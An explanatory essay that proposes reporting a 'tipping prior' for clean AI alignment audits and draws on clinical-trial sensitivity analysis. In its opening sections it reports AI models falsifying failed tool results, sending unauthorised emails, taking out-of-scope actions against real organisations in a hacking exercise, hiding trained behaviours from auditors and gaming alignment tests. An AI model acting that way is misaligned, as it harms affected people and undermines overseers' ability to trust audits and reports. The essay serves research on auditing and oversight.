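# The highest prior probability of misalignment at which a clean AI audit can still justify deployment

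## What a clean audit leaves undecided

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before release. These tests include an alignment audit, which searches for goals or tendencies that the developer did not intend and that the model may not show openly. An audit that finds something dangerous gives the developer an obvious reason to hold the model back, but a clean result is harder to act on. It usually lowers the probability that the model is dangerous, but the remaining risk depends on how probable danger was before the audit, and people disagree widely about that. The *tipping prior* is a way to report a clean result without first settling this disagreement. It is the highest probability of misalignment that someone could have held before the audit and still accept deployment after a clean result.

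Misalignment here must mean a specific kind of dangerous goal or tendency that a model either has or lacks. Used more loosely, the term covers both models that flatter their users and models that would sabotage safety research. An audit might catch nearly all of the first kind and hardly any of the second, so a probability of misalignment in general means little.

### What auditors look for, and how they miss it

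*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. The auditor, a person or another AI model, mostly questions the model and puts it in invented situations where it could gain by misbehaving. Sometimes the auditor also examines the model's internal computations.

An audit counts as clean here if it finds no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, even if it finds other faults. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed the risks of its model Claude Opus 4.6 and reported "no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that a model would pursue across many different situations while hiding them. In the same assessment, it recorded the model sending unauthorised emails and falsifying the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic made a weaker claim about dangerous behaviour that appears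 only in narrow circumstances, and acknowledged that undiscovered cases might exist.

An audit can miss a problem simply because the auditors looked in the wrong place. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described a search through roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems on the open internet. The search found three incidents but skipped a set of transcripts. When staff came across these in August, they found a fourth incident from January, so the evidence had gone unread for about seven months. A much wider scan, of about 481 million transcripts, then found no others of similar or worse severity. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that had the clean result in February. It does not refute that result, because the testers had told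 Claude that it was working in a simulation, and a model can break into a target it believes is simulated without having any hidden goal.

A short test can miss intermittent behaviour even when the auditor is looking in the right place. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also from Anthropic, in nine of those runs the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If each run independently had that 21% chance, a tester who stopped after five runs would have seen no such actions about 31% of the time. After ten runs, the chance of having seen none would still be about 10%.

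Concealment is the more worrying possibility, and Sheshadri and colleagues built their benchmark around it. They trained 56 models to have one hidden behaviour each, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, and then trained them further not to confess it. An AI investigator examined each model repeatedly and made ten guesses at the behaviour at the end of every run. It named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only talk to the model, and in 58% with the best tool tried. In the remaining 42%, the investigator guessed wrong ten times, which is different from declaring a model clean. It also knew from the start that every model had something to hide, so 42% is not quite the rate at which audits miss misalignment. The experiment does show that a competent search can often fail against a model trained to resist it.

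### Counting 1,000 models

A clean result should lower the estimated probability that a model is misaligned, but not to zero, because audits miss some misaligned models. Suppose 1,000 models go through the same audit and 100 of them are misaligned. The audit catches 70 of the misaligned models and passes the other 30. It also passes 810 of the 900 aligned models and wrongly flags the other 90. So 840 models get a clean result, and 30 of those, or 3.6%, are misaligned, compared with 10% of all the models audited.

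The *prior* is the probability that a model is misaligned, judged without the audit's results, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The *miss rate* is the probability that a misaligned model gets a clean result, here 30%, and the *pass rate* is the probability that an aligned model gets one, here 90%. The *posterior* is the probability that a model is misaligned given its clean result, here 3.6%.

People easily confuse the miss rate with the posterior. The miss rate is the share of misaligned models that pass the audit, while the posterior is the share of passing models that are misaligned. If an audit misses 30% of misaligned models, the chance that a passing model is misaligned need not be 30%, and it can't be calculated from the miss rate alone.

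A clean result is three times as probable for an aligned model as for a misaligned one (90% against 30%). This ratio, the *likelihood ratio* of a clean result, measures how far the result should shift a reader's belief. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that a capable model might hide its unsafe behaviour from evaluators, in which case passing the test could itself be a sign that the model is deceptive. That would require misaligned models to pass more often than aligned ones, which would put the ratio below one. In an extreme but arithmetically possible case, 95 of the 100 misaligned models pass because they take care to look perfect, while aligned models still fail over small things 10% of the time. Then 95 of the 905 passing models are misaligned, or 10.5%, slightly more than the 10% before the audit.

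The thousand models are imaginary. A doctor interpreting a screening test can often look up how common the disease is among similar patients, but nobody has a thousand real frontier models, with the misaligned ones identified, from which to calculate a base rate. The prior for a real model is a judgement based on evidence such as how its developer trained it and how earlier models behaved. Two informed people can look at the same evidence and reach very different priors.

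### From probability to a verdict

Deciding whether to deploy requires two numbers besides the posterior: the harm probability and the tolerance. The *harm probability* is the chance that a misaligned model, deployed with its safeguards, causes unacceptable harm. A misaligned model may do no serious harm, because monitoring catches it or because it lacks the ability or the opportunity. Multiplying the posterior by the harm probability gives the *residual risk*, so with a harm probability of 10%, the 3.6% posterior gives a residual risk of about 0.36%. The *tolerance* is the highest residual risk that the decision-maker will accept. A tolerance of 1% keeps the arithmetic easy, though a real tolerance for a catastrophe would presumably be far lower.

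Someone has to choose that tolerance and defend it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) uses "residual risk" for the risk of harm that remains after alignment methods and safety measures, and argues that taking every available measure does not by itself make that risk acceptable. The risk must also be limited and justified, and the assessment must stay open to revision. A numerical tolerance limits the risk but does not justify it. Developers sometimes omit both the limit and the justification. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's structured argument that its models could not scheme effectively against their overseers. The reviewers took the objections DeepMind had left unresolved to be risks it considered acceptable, and found that it had neither quantified them nor explained why they were acceptable.

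Two readers of the imaginary audit agree on the miss rate, the pass rate, a harm probability of 10% and a tolerance of 1%, but they start from different priors. One starts from 1% because she thinks current training methods hardly ever produce the misalignment in question. The other thinks they produce it fairly often and starts from 30%. The table repeats the count for these two priors and two in between.

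| Prior | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned models that pass | Posterior | Residual risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 891 | 0.34% | 0.03% | Deploy |
| 10% | 30 | 810 | 3.6% | 0.36% | Deploy |
| 25% | 75 | 675 | 10% | 1% | Exactly at the tolerance |
| 30% | 90 | 630 | 12.5% | 1.25% | Do not deploy |

The first reader would deploy the model and the second would not, though neither has made a mistake. Rereading the audit would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about the audit, but a stronger audit could lead them to the same decision. With a miss rate of 10%, only 30 of the second reader's 300 misaligned models would pass, the residual risk would fall to about 0.45%, and both readers would deploy.

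### Reporting the threshold

An auditor who wants to publish a posterior has to pick a prior first. An auditor who starts from 10% would publish 3.6%, and a reader who starts from 30% could not tell from that number that their own posterior should be 12.5%. Readers can also mistake the effect of the prior for a finding of the audit. An auditor who starts from 1% would publish 0.34%, which sounds like the result of a rigorous audit, although most of the reassurance comes from the prior.

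The auditor can instead publish the prior at which the verdict changes. In the example this is 25%, because the table shows that at that prior the residual risk after a clean result exactly equals the tolerance. (A later section derives the general formula.) The auditor can then report that, on the stated assumptions, the clean result supports deployment for anyone whose prior was no higher than 25%. This tells a reader at 1% that the result supports deployment and a reader at 30% that it does not, without the auditor having to choose between their priors.

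The likelihood ratio alone is not enough to decide whether to deploy, because that decision also depends on a harm probability and a tolerance. Publishing only the ratio would still serve readers who are comfortable with odds and have already settled on a tolerance. The tipping prior includes both the harm probability and the tolerance, which makes it more useful for a decision but also easier to dispute. In the example, cutting the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% lowers the tipping prior from 25% to about 2.9%, even though the audit is unchanged. Publishing a tipping prior without its assumptions would therefore be nearly as opaque as publishing a posterior without its prior.

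Used with care, the method separates what the audit showed from what the reader already believed, but it cannot determine which prior is right. A tipping prior of 25% is a threshold, not an estimate of the model's chance of being misaligned, and it should reassure only those who have some reason to put that chance below 25%. If the people responsible for a decision hold priors on both sides of the threshold, they can use the calculation to identify what they disagree about, but they still have to debate which prior is right.

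Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk of an AI system working against human control, and that developers' scores on alignment tests may partly reflect training that taught the models to game them. If so, the miss rate is uncertain, and a precise-looking threshold could hide as much guesswork as it removes. Cotra proposes that outside investigators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can "form their own views". The tipping prior suits that aim because it openly leaves one large judgement to the reader, but it is only a summary and needs the evidence published beside it.

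### Whether anyone uses it

A limited search in 2026 found no AI risk report that gives a tipping prior, though a wider one might find an example. Anthropic has published its verdicts and priors in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic judged the overall risk from its Claude Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models". The February report on Claude Opus 4.6 called dangerous coherent goals "relatively unlikely" in any model trained by the company's current methods, a phrase that readers could accept whether they put the probability at 1% or 20%.

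Guidance for developers has not required more than this. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) say that reports should present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and put bounds on uncertainty where possible, because they consider false precision worse than admitted uncertainty. Their reporting standards include neither a prior nor a threshold for one. The nearest existing practice may be in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). In its invented example, a safety team assigns prior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65 to two possible objections to its case, to help decide which to investigate first. The paper advises the team to check how sensitive the ranking is to the weights it chose. Those priors concern flaws in an argument, not whether the model is misaligned.

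The tipping prior is therefore best regarded as a proposal, though it combines established methods. The count of 1,000 models applies Bayes' theorem using whole numbers, and doctors reason the same way about a negative test. Working backwards from a conclusion to the prior it would require is a known statistical technique called reverse-Bayes analysis. The practice of reporting the point at which a conclusion changes comes from clinical trials, where statisticians ask how unfavourable the missing patients' results would have to be before a drug's apparent benefit disappeared.

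## Tipping-point analysis in clinical trials

Patients often leave a clinical trial before the researchers have measured their outcomes. One patient may stop coming because the drug made her ill, another because he felt better. If the patients who left the drug group did worse than those who stayed, analyzing only those who stayed makes the drug look better than it is.

The US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) explains why a trial's data alone cannot establish a group's average outcome when some patients' outcomes are missing. That average combines the average among patients whose outcomes the researchers measured and the average among the rest. The trial supplies the first average and the number of patients in each part, but no information about the second. A bigger trial does not help, because it has more missing outcomes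 too.

Analysts therefore have to make an assumption about the patients who left. A common starting point, called *missing at random*, is that they would have fared like patients who stayed and had similar recorded histories. Other assumptions can fit the recorded data just as well and lead to quite different conclusions about the drug. In a tipping-point analysis, the statistician works out how wrong the starting assumption would have to be to overturn the trial's conclusion.

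### Worsening the missing outcomes

The usual technique is *delta adjustment*. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, then measures how many points each patient improves on a symptom scale. Twenty patients leave each group. The 80 who stay on the drug improve by 10 points on average, and the 80 who stay on placebo improve by 6. For simplicity, the trial succeeds if the drug group's average improvement exceeds the placebo group's by more than 3 points.

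The statistician first fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that patients who left each group improved as much as those who stayed, which is 10 points for the 20 who left the drug group and 6 for the 20 who left the placebo group. The difference between the groups is then 4 points, a success. Next she lowers the filled-in outcomes in the drug group by an amount called delta. With a delta of 2, the patients who left the drug group improve by 8 points, the whole group's average falls to 9.6 and the difference shrinks to 3.6. She repeats the analysis with larger deltas. At a delta of 5, the drug group's average is 9 and the difference is exactly 3, which no longer counts as a success, so the tipping point is 5.

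Clinicians then judge whether a delta of 5 is plausible. It would mean that patients who left the drug group improved by only 5 points, slightly less than the placebo patients who stayed. If patients who stop taking the drug merely lose its benefit, they should improve as much as the placebo patients. That corresponds to a delta of 4, and the result still holds. If many of them left because the drug was harming them, a delta of 5 or more is easy to believe. The trial's records of why patients left would help clinicians decide which explanation is more likely.

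In a real analysis, the statistician fills in each missing outcome many times with random variation and repeats the significance test for every delta, because significance depends on the spread of the outcomes as well as their average. CAMIS's *SAS Tipping Point (Delta Adjustment)*, a tutorial from a project that compares statistical software, uses data from an antidepressant trial with 84 patients on the drug and 88 on placebo. About a quarter of each group stopped treatment, and the trial has no measurements for them after that. Under the missing-at-random assumption, depression scores fell by 2.8 points more on the drug than on placebo (p = 0.013). The difference stops being significant when delta, raised one point at a time, reaches 3. At that point it is about 2.1 points (p = 0.07).

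How reassuring a three-point delta is depends on the assumption it starts from. The tutorial also starts from a harsher assumption, that patients who stopped the drug went on to fare like placebo patients. This gives nearly the same difference, 2.1 points, but the result is not significant even before any delta is added. The trial's conclusion therefore fails if the patients who stopped the drug simply lost its benefit, which is plausible.

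### Varying both groups

So far the analysis has changed only the drug group's missing outcomes, but the placebo group's leavers may also differ from its stayers. A two-way analysis gives each group its own delta. In the table for the imaginary trial, each cell shows the difference between the groups, and the trial succeeds only where that difference is above 3. A negative delta means the leavers did better than the stayers.

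| Delta in the drug group | Placebo delta of −3 | Placebo delta of 0 | Placebo delta of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The single tipping point of 5 is now a diagonal boundary through the table. If leavers in the placebo group also did 3 points worse than stayers, the result doesn't fail until the drug group's delta reaches 8. If the placebo leavers did 3 points better, perhaps because they recovered and lost interest, the result fails at a drug delta of only 2. In this example, the result depends on the gap between the two deltas, which the one-way analysis could not show. The National Research Council panel drew the same kind of picture for a trial in diabetic neuropathy, a form of nerve damage, with contour lines joining the pairs of deltas that gave equally strong evidence for the drug.

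### What the official guidance asks for

The panel recommended that every trial report include, among its main findings, a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions. It was less definite about how to use the results in a decision, because it found no scientific consensus on this. Analysts could report the range of results across all plausible assumptions, or average over the assumptions, which the panel thought might suit cases with reliable prior information. They could also look for the assumptions that would overturn the conclusion, which is tipping-point analysis, though the panel did not call it that. A result is then equivocal if a plausible assumption would overturn it. If only extreme assumptions would, the panel considered it reasonable to keep the original conclusion.

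*E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is the American edition of a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulation across countries. The guideline gives tipping-point analysis as one way to describe a result's robustness, in which the analyst reports how far the assumptions must fail before the statistical or clinical interpretation changes. It recommends that companies specify their sensitivity analyses in advance. It also warns that changing several assumptions at once can make it hard to see which of them mattered, and says the need for analyses that do this should be judged case by case.

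The ICH guideline also suggests a source of evidence about missing patients. Some patients stop treatment but stay in the trial and still have their symptoms measured. Their outcomes can inform the assumptions about patients who stopped treatment and then left the trial. This helps in judging a delta, but only if the patients who stayed resemble those who left.

### What a tipping point can establish

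A result that tips only under extreme assumptions looks more robust than one that tips easily, but this comparison depends a good deal on how the analyst builds those assumptions. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Oodally, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two approaches for trials that measure how long patients go before an event such as the return of a cancer. In a model-based analysis, the analyst multiplies the missing patients' hazard by delta. The hazard is the rate at which patients who have not yet had the event go on to have it. In a model-free analysis, the analyst reassigns the outcomes of a growing share of the missing patients, for instance by counting them as having had the event on the day they left.

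The same trial can look robust under one approach and fragile under the other. ExteNET tested the drug neratinib in women with early breast cancer, and 5.6% of the neratinib group dropped out, against 1.8% of the placebo group. Using data reconstructed from the published survival curves, Oodally and colleagues found that the benefit lost statistical significance when they raised the hazard of the neratinib dropouts by 112%, or when they counted 11% of those dropouts as having had the event when they left. They warn against comparing the two figures, because the first is a percentage change in a rate and the second is a percentage of patients.

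Oodally and colleagues also simulated trials of 2,000 patients to see what moves a tipping point. A stronger drug effect made results harder to overturn. Several factors unrelated to whether the drug works could have the same effect, including the number of missing patients, when they left and which survival model the statistician used to fill in their outcomes. Replacing one standard model with another moved the tipping point by up to 27% in analyses that lowered the hazard and by up to 175% in analyses that raised it. An extreme tipping point therefore doesn't by itself prove that a drug has a strong effect.

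People can also still disagree about whether a tipping point is plausible after they have seen it. The CodeBreaK 200 trial compared sotorasib with the older drug docetaxel in lung cancer, and patients knew which drug they were assigned. About 13% of the docetaxel group never took it, compared with about 1% of the sotorasib group. Sotorasib appeared to delay the cancer's progression, but the FDA calculated that the result would fail if the early dropouts from the docetaxel group had a 55% lower risk than its model otherwise implied. The drug's sponsor replied that the FDA's assumptions about those patients were too optimistic, and presented a model-free analysis to support the result.

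When Oodally and colleagues repeated the model-based analysis on reconstructed data, the result tipped at a 49% reduction in hazard. In clinical terms, the docetaxel dropouts would have to progress at a rate roughly a quarter lower than patients taking sotorasib. The researchers thought this improbable because the dropouts had few other treatments available. But when they plotted the docetaxel group's survival curve at the tipping point, the shift did not look unreasonable, which they thought might support the FDA's doubts. The analysis narrowed the dispute to an assumption about some two dozen patients, but that assumption remained open to argument because it looked less plausible as a hazard ratio than as a survival curve.

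### Varying the prior: belimumab in children

Delta describes how unmeasured patients fared, so it is not a prior probability. A trial in which analysts varied the prior itself is a closer precedent for the tipping prior. Systemic lupus erythematosus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, is rare in children. The lupus drug belimumab had been on the US market for adults since 2011, and its maker had to test the intravenous form in children too. According to FDA's *LEADER 3D*, a case study for drug developers, the company planned to recruit 100 patients aged 5 to 17 but reached 93, even after relaxing the entry criteria.

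The trial randomly assigned 53 of them to belimumab and 40 to placebo, on top of their usual treatment. After 52 weeks, 52.8% of the belimumab group and 43.6% of the placebo group had responded, meaning their disease activity had fallen substantially and they had not become worse in other respects. The odds of responding were 1.5 times as high on belimumab, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 3.5, so on these results alone the drug might have helped children a great deal or made them worse.

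Two much larger adult trials had used the same measure of response. In one, 43% of adults responded at the same dose, compared with 34% on placebo; in the other, 58% responded, compared with 44% on placebo. Nobody doubted that these results were relevant to children, but it was unclear how much weight to give them. Pooling them with the children's data would have meant assuming that the drug works equally well in both groups, and the adults would have outnumbered the children by about twelve to one. Ignoring them would have discarded most of the evidence about the drug.

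At the FDA's request, the company used a *robust mixture prior*, which blends two views of the drug's effect in children:

prior = w × (prior based on the adult results) + (1 − w) × (weak prior)

The adult-based part is centred on an effect like the one in adults. The weak part is centred on no effect and carries about as much information as a very small number of patients. The weight w on the adult-based part lies between 0 and 1, and the FDA interprets it as the probability that the drug's efficacy is similar in children and adults. The mixture is "robust" because this weight changes with the children's results. Bayes' theorem raises it if they agree with the adults' results and lowers it if they conflict strongly.

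The analysts tried every prior weight from 0 to 1. They looked for a posterior probability of at least 97.5% that belimumab has a positive effect in children, which corresponds to the usual standard for statistical significance. Prior weights of 0.55 or more met this threshold. Someone who thought, before seeing the children's trial, that the adult results were at least 55% likely to carry over to children could therefore conclude after seeing it that the drug works in children.

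In *Application of Bayesian Statistics to Support Approval of Intravenous Belimumab in Children*, FDA staff (Pottackal, Travis and colleagues, 2019) considered a weight of at least 55% reasonable because the patients and the studies were so similar. For example, children and adults had similar disease characteristics at the start and similar amounts of the drug in their blood. In April 2019 the FDA approved the treatment, the first for children with lupus. Besides the Bayesian analysis, the case for approval included the adult trials themselves, a lower risk of severe flares among the children on belimumab and the lack of any approved alternative. The FDA case study explicitly connects the analysis to the tipping-point logic in the ICH guideline.

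The one clear weakness of the analysis was that the company ran it after the trial was over, so the reviewers already knew the 55% figure when they judged whether it was reasonable. It is hard to know whether they would have objected if the calculation had required 65%. The FDA's case study advises companies to plan such analyses before they see the data, and the CAMIS tutorial says that people should agree on the acceptable range for delta beforehand.

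Borrowing from adult trials has since become more common. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) cites supporting analyses for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin. Reviewers accepted the adult data as relevant because the underlying disease process is similar in children, even though type 2 diabetes progresses differently in them.

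### How the prior weight tips a result

*Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general method and applies it to mepolizumab, a drug for severe asthma. The trial had 551 adults but only 25 adolescents. The drug halved the rate of asthma attacks in adults. Among the adolescents the rate was 33% lower on the drug, but the confidence interval ran from 83% lower to more than two and a half times as high. Best and colleagues raised the weight on the adult results in steps of 0.05 and found that the evidence for adolescents became convincing between 0.65 and 0.70.

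Their published estimates are detailed enough to show why. The adolescents' results are about 4.6 times as probable under the adult-based prior as under the weak one. Suppose a reader starts with a weight of 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3 that the adult results apply. Multiplying those odds by 4.6 gives about 10.8 to 1, or a probability of 91.5%. If the adult results do apply, a benefit is practically certain. If they do not, the adolescents' own data still make a benefit about 71% probable. The overall probability of benefit is therefore

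0.915 × 1 + 0.085 × 0.71 ≈ 0.975

which just reaches the required 97.5%. A reader who starts from 60% ends at about 96.3% and falls short.

The figure of 4.6 plays the same role as the likelihood ratio of a clean audit, but it depends on how broad the weak prior is. The central 95% of that prior runs from a thousandfold reduction in asthma attacks to a thousandfold increase. Because it gives so much of its probability to implausibly large effects, almost any realistic result fits the adult-based prior better. A narrower weak prior would have given a smaller ratio.

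The threshold rises when the adolescent results are worse. Best and colleagues recalculated it for hypothetical adolescents who had 25% more attacks on the drug than on placebo, and the weight required on the adult results rose to 0.95. With twice as many attacks, it rose to 1, so only someone already certain that the adult results applied could have concluded that the drug worked. Best and colleagues call their approach a kind of reverse-Bayes analysis and recommend it for decision-makers with different prior beliefs.

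### From drugs to AI models

The tipping prior follows the same basic logic as these analyses. Each conclusion depends on something the data alone cannot show: how the missing patients fared, how far to trust the adult results in the children's trial, or how probable misalignment was before the audit began. The analyst calculates where the conclusion changes, and people who know the subject then judge which side of that point is plausible. That judgement can be fairly coarse. The belimumab reviewers only had to agree that the weight on the adult results was at least 55%, and readers of an audit only have to agree whether the prior probability of misalignment is above or below the tipping prior.

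Drug reviewers, however, have far more evidence to draw on. Clinicians have watched many patients stop taking similar drugs, the placebo group provides a benchmark within the trial, and some patients who stop treatment can still be measured. The belimumab reviewers could compare the course of the disease and blood levels of the drug between children and adults. No comparable record exists for judging a prior for misalignment, so readers who disagree about whether it is above or below the tipping point have much less evidence to resolve their disagreement.

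The thresholds also run in opposite directions. The belimumab threshold is a minimum prior weight on a favourable hypothesis, that the drug works in children much as it does in adults, whereas an audit's threshold is a maximum prior on an unfavourable one, that the model is misaligned. The 25% threshold from the imaginary audit of 1,000 models could be restated as a minimum, since a prior of at most 25% for misalignment is the same as a prior of at least 75% for its absence. But anyone comparing the two fields has to keep track of whether a higher or lower threshold is better. Stronger results in the children's trial would have pushed the required weight below 55%, whereas a stronger audit, with the same tolerance and harm probability, would push the tipping prior above 25%.

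## Calculating the tipping prior

The belimumab analysts found their 55% by trying one prior weight after another until the conclusion changed. An auditor can calculate the threshold directly from Bayes' theorem, because there are only two possibilities, misaligned or not. Statisticians usually start with a prior and some evidence and calculate a posterior. In *reverse-Bayes analysis*, they first decide which posterior they would need, then calculate the prior that leads to it.

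### Bayes' theorem in reverse

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. To turn a probability into odds, divide it by one minus itself. To go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds. Bayes' theorem then takes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

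Dividing the posterior odds by the ratio in brackets gives the prior odds, and that division is the whole of the reversal.

*Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception in 1950. Good imagined a person guessing random digits between 0 and 9. Someone with the power would always be right, and anyone else would have a one in ten chance each time, so three correct guesses in a row are 1,000 times as probable if the power is real. Believers and sceptics who disagree about the prior can still agree on how low it must be for the power to remain more likely unreal than real. After three correct guesses, the prior odds that the power is real must be below 1 to 1,000. After 20, they must be below 1 to 10²⁰, which is hard to defend.

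Matthews applied the same reversal to medical findings. In the *Analysis of Credibility*, which Matthews (2018), in *Beyond ‘significance’*, sets out in full, the analyst takes a statistically significant result and calculates how sceptical someone would have to have been beforehand to remain unconvinced by it. The sceptic's prior is centred on no effect, and the calculation gives its width. Held and colleagues work through the RECOVERY trial, in which corticosteroids reduced the odds of death among hospital patients with COVID-19 by about 41%. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for such ratios, the trial's 95% confidence interval ran from −0.82 to −0.25. The limit of the sceptic's prior is then

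(0.82 − 0.25)² ÷ (4 × √(0.82 × 0.25)) ≈ 0.18

which corresponds to a reduction of about 16% in the odds of death. So a doctor with good reason to think that these drugs were unlikely to cut the odds by more than 16% could still doubt the result. Pooling RECOVERY with six other trials lowers that limit to 12% and leaves the sceptic less room. Matthews requires the sceptic to be "fair-minded", which rules out a prior that puts all its weight on no effect, because no data could ever shift it.

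The pharmacologist David Colquhoun's calculation is closer to the audit problem because it compares just two hypotheses. In *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2017) calculated the prior at which a p-value of 0.05 would leave a 5% chance that the finding is a fluke, as many researchers believe it does. In a well-designed experiment with 16 subjects in each group, a p-value of 0.05 is only about 2.76 times as probable if the effect is real as if there is none. A 5% chance of a fluke means posterior odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a real effect, so the prior odds must be 19 ÷ 2.76, or about 6.9 to 1. The experimenter would need to be 87% sure of the effect before starting. With a p-value of 0.01 the required prior falls to 55%, and with 0.001 to 16%. Colquhoun recommended that researchers publish this required prior beside the p-value, and accepted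 that judging whether it is plausible is subjective.

The required prior also depends on how the analyst describes the evidence. Colquhoun takes the evidence to be a p-value of exactly 0.05. If the evidence is instead that the p-value was 0.05 or lower, the ratio in the same experiment is 15.6 and the required prior drops from 87% to 55%. Colquhoun (2019), in *A response to critiques of ‘The reproducibility of research’*, calls the choice of the exact value reasonable but concedes that it was arbitrary and that there are endless ways to calculate the risk of a false positive. An analyst who works backwards therefore still has to decide how strong the evidence is, even without having to choose a prior. Auditors similarly have to decide whether a clean result means only a spotless report or also includes a report with a few odd transcripts that they managed to explain, and the miss rate and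 pass rate must both use the same definition.

### Deriving the formula for an audit

In an audit, the claim in question is that the model is misaligned, and the evidence is the clean result. Write p for the prior, m for the miss rate and s for the pass rate. Among all the models that might have gone through the audit, a share p × m are misaligned and pass, and a share (1 − p) × s are aligned and pass. The posterior is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

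posterior = pm / (pm + (1 − p)s)

Dividing the misaligned models that pass by the aligned ones that pass gives the same thing in odds:

posterior odds = pm / ((1 − p)s) = prior odds × m/s

The decision-maker accepts deployment when the posterior multiplied by the harm probability, h, is no higher than the tolerance, t. The highest acceptable posterior, q, is therefore

q = t/h

The tipping prior, p*, is the prior that leaves the posterior exactly at q. Substituting both into the odds equation gives

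odds(q) = odds(p*) × m/s

and multiplying both sides by s/m gives

odds(p*) = odds(q) × s/m

Turning the odds back into a probability produces the formula:

p* = qs / (qs + (1 − q)m)

Held and colleagues use the same formula to find how high the prior probability of "no effect" can be if the false positive risk is to stay at a chosen level. Their acceptable false positive risk replaces q, and their Bayes factor replaces m/s.

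The formula applies only when the tolerated risk is lower than the probability that a misaligned model causes unacceptable harm. If both are 10%, even a model known to be misaligned is acceptable, so no prior would change the verdict.

Doctors already use this calculation to decide which patients a negative test can clear. *Derivation of a HEAR Pathway for Emergency Department Chest Pain Patients* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses it to identify patients who can safely go home after one blood test for a heart attack instead of two. The researchers allowed a probability of at most 0.1% that a cleared patient was having a heart attack. A low reading on the first test was 40 times as likely in patients without a heart attack as in patients with one, so the highest acceptable prior was just under 4%. A score based on history, electrocardiogram, age and risk factors quickly identified patients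 who were safely below that limit, so the hospital did not need an exact prior for each patient. None of the 1,496 patients whom the rule would have cleared turned out to be having a heart attack at that visit, although the researchers tested the rule on the same records they had used to derive it.

### The main example

The imaginary audit described earlier has a miss rate of 30%, a pass rate of 90% and a harm probability of 10%. Lowering the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% reduces the acceptable posterior to 0.1% ÷ 10%, or 1%.

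An acceptable posterior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is three, so the tipping odds are 3 to 99, or 1 to 33. As a probability that is 1 in 34, or 2.9%. The formula gives the same answer:

p* = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.009 / 0.306 ≈ 2.9%

Counting models confirms the calculation. Suppose 100 of 3,400 models are misaligned. The audit passes 30 of the misaligned models and 2,970 of the 3,300 aligned ones, so 30 of the 3,000 passing models, or 1%, are misaligned.

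Working forwards from a prior on each side of the threshold confirms it. Someone who starts from 2% ends with a posterior of about 0.68% and a residual risk of 0.07%, which is within the tolerance. Someone who starts from 10% has a residual risk of 0.36%, as in the earlier count, but this is now more than three times the tolerance, so they should not deploy.

Without an audit, the prior is also the final probability, so the highest acceptable prior equals the acceptable posterior of 1%. A clean result raises the highest acceptable prior to 2.9%, which changes the decision only for people whose priors lie between those two figures. Anyone below 1% would have deployed the model untested, and anyone above 2.9% would still refuse. A bad result can change the decision for someone below 1%. For example, it would raise a prior of 0.5% to about 3.4% and stop the deployment.

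### How a better audit moves the threshold

The table keeps the acceptable posterior at 1% and the pass rate at 90%, and varies only the miss rate.

| Miss rate (m) | Likelihood ratio (s/m) | Tipping odds | Tipping prior (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1 to 55 | 1.8% |
| 30% | 3 | 1 to 33 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 9 | 1 to 11 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 to 11 | 47.6% |

A clean result from an audit that misses half of all misaligned models does little to justify deployment. Even if the audit catches 90% of them, a clean result cannot justify deployment for someone whose prior is 10%. The tipping prior rises most at the bottom of the table, where cutting the miss rate from 10% to 1% adds 39 percentage points, while cutting it from 50% to 30% adds only about one.

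The tipping odds equal the acceptable odds multiplied by s/m, so cutting the miss rate to a tenth always multiplies them by ten. The tipping prior also rises nearly tenfold when it is small, but it rises by a smaller factor as it approaches 100%. Cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.1%, for example, would raise the tipping prior only from 47.6% to about 90%. Auditors should therefore compare audits by their likelihood ratios, because the same proportional improvement can raise the tipping prior by many percentage points or very few, depending on where it starts.

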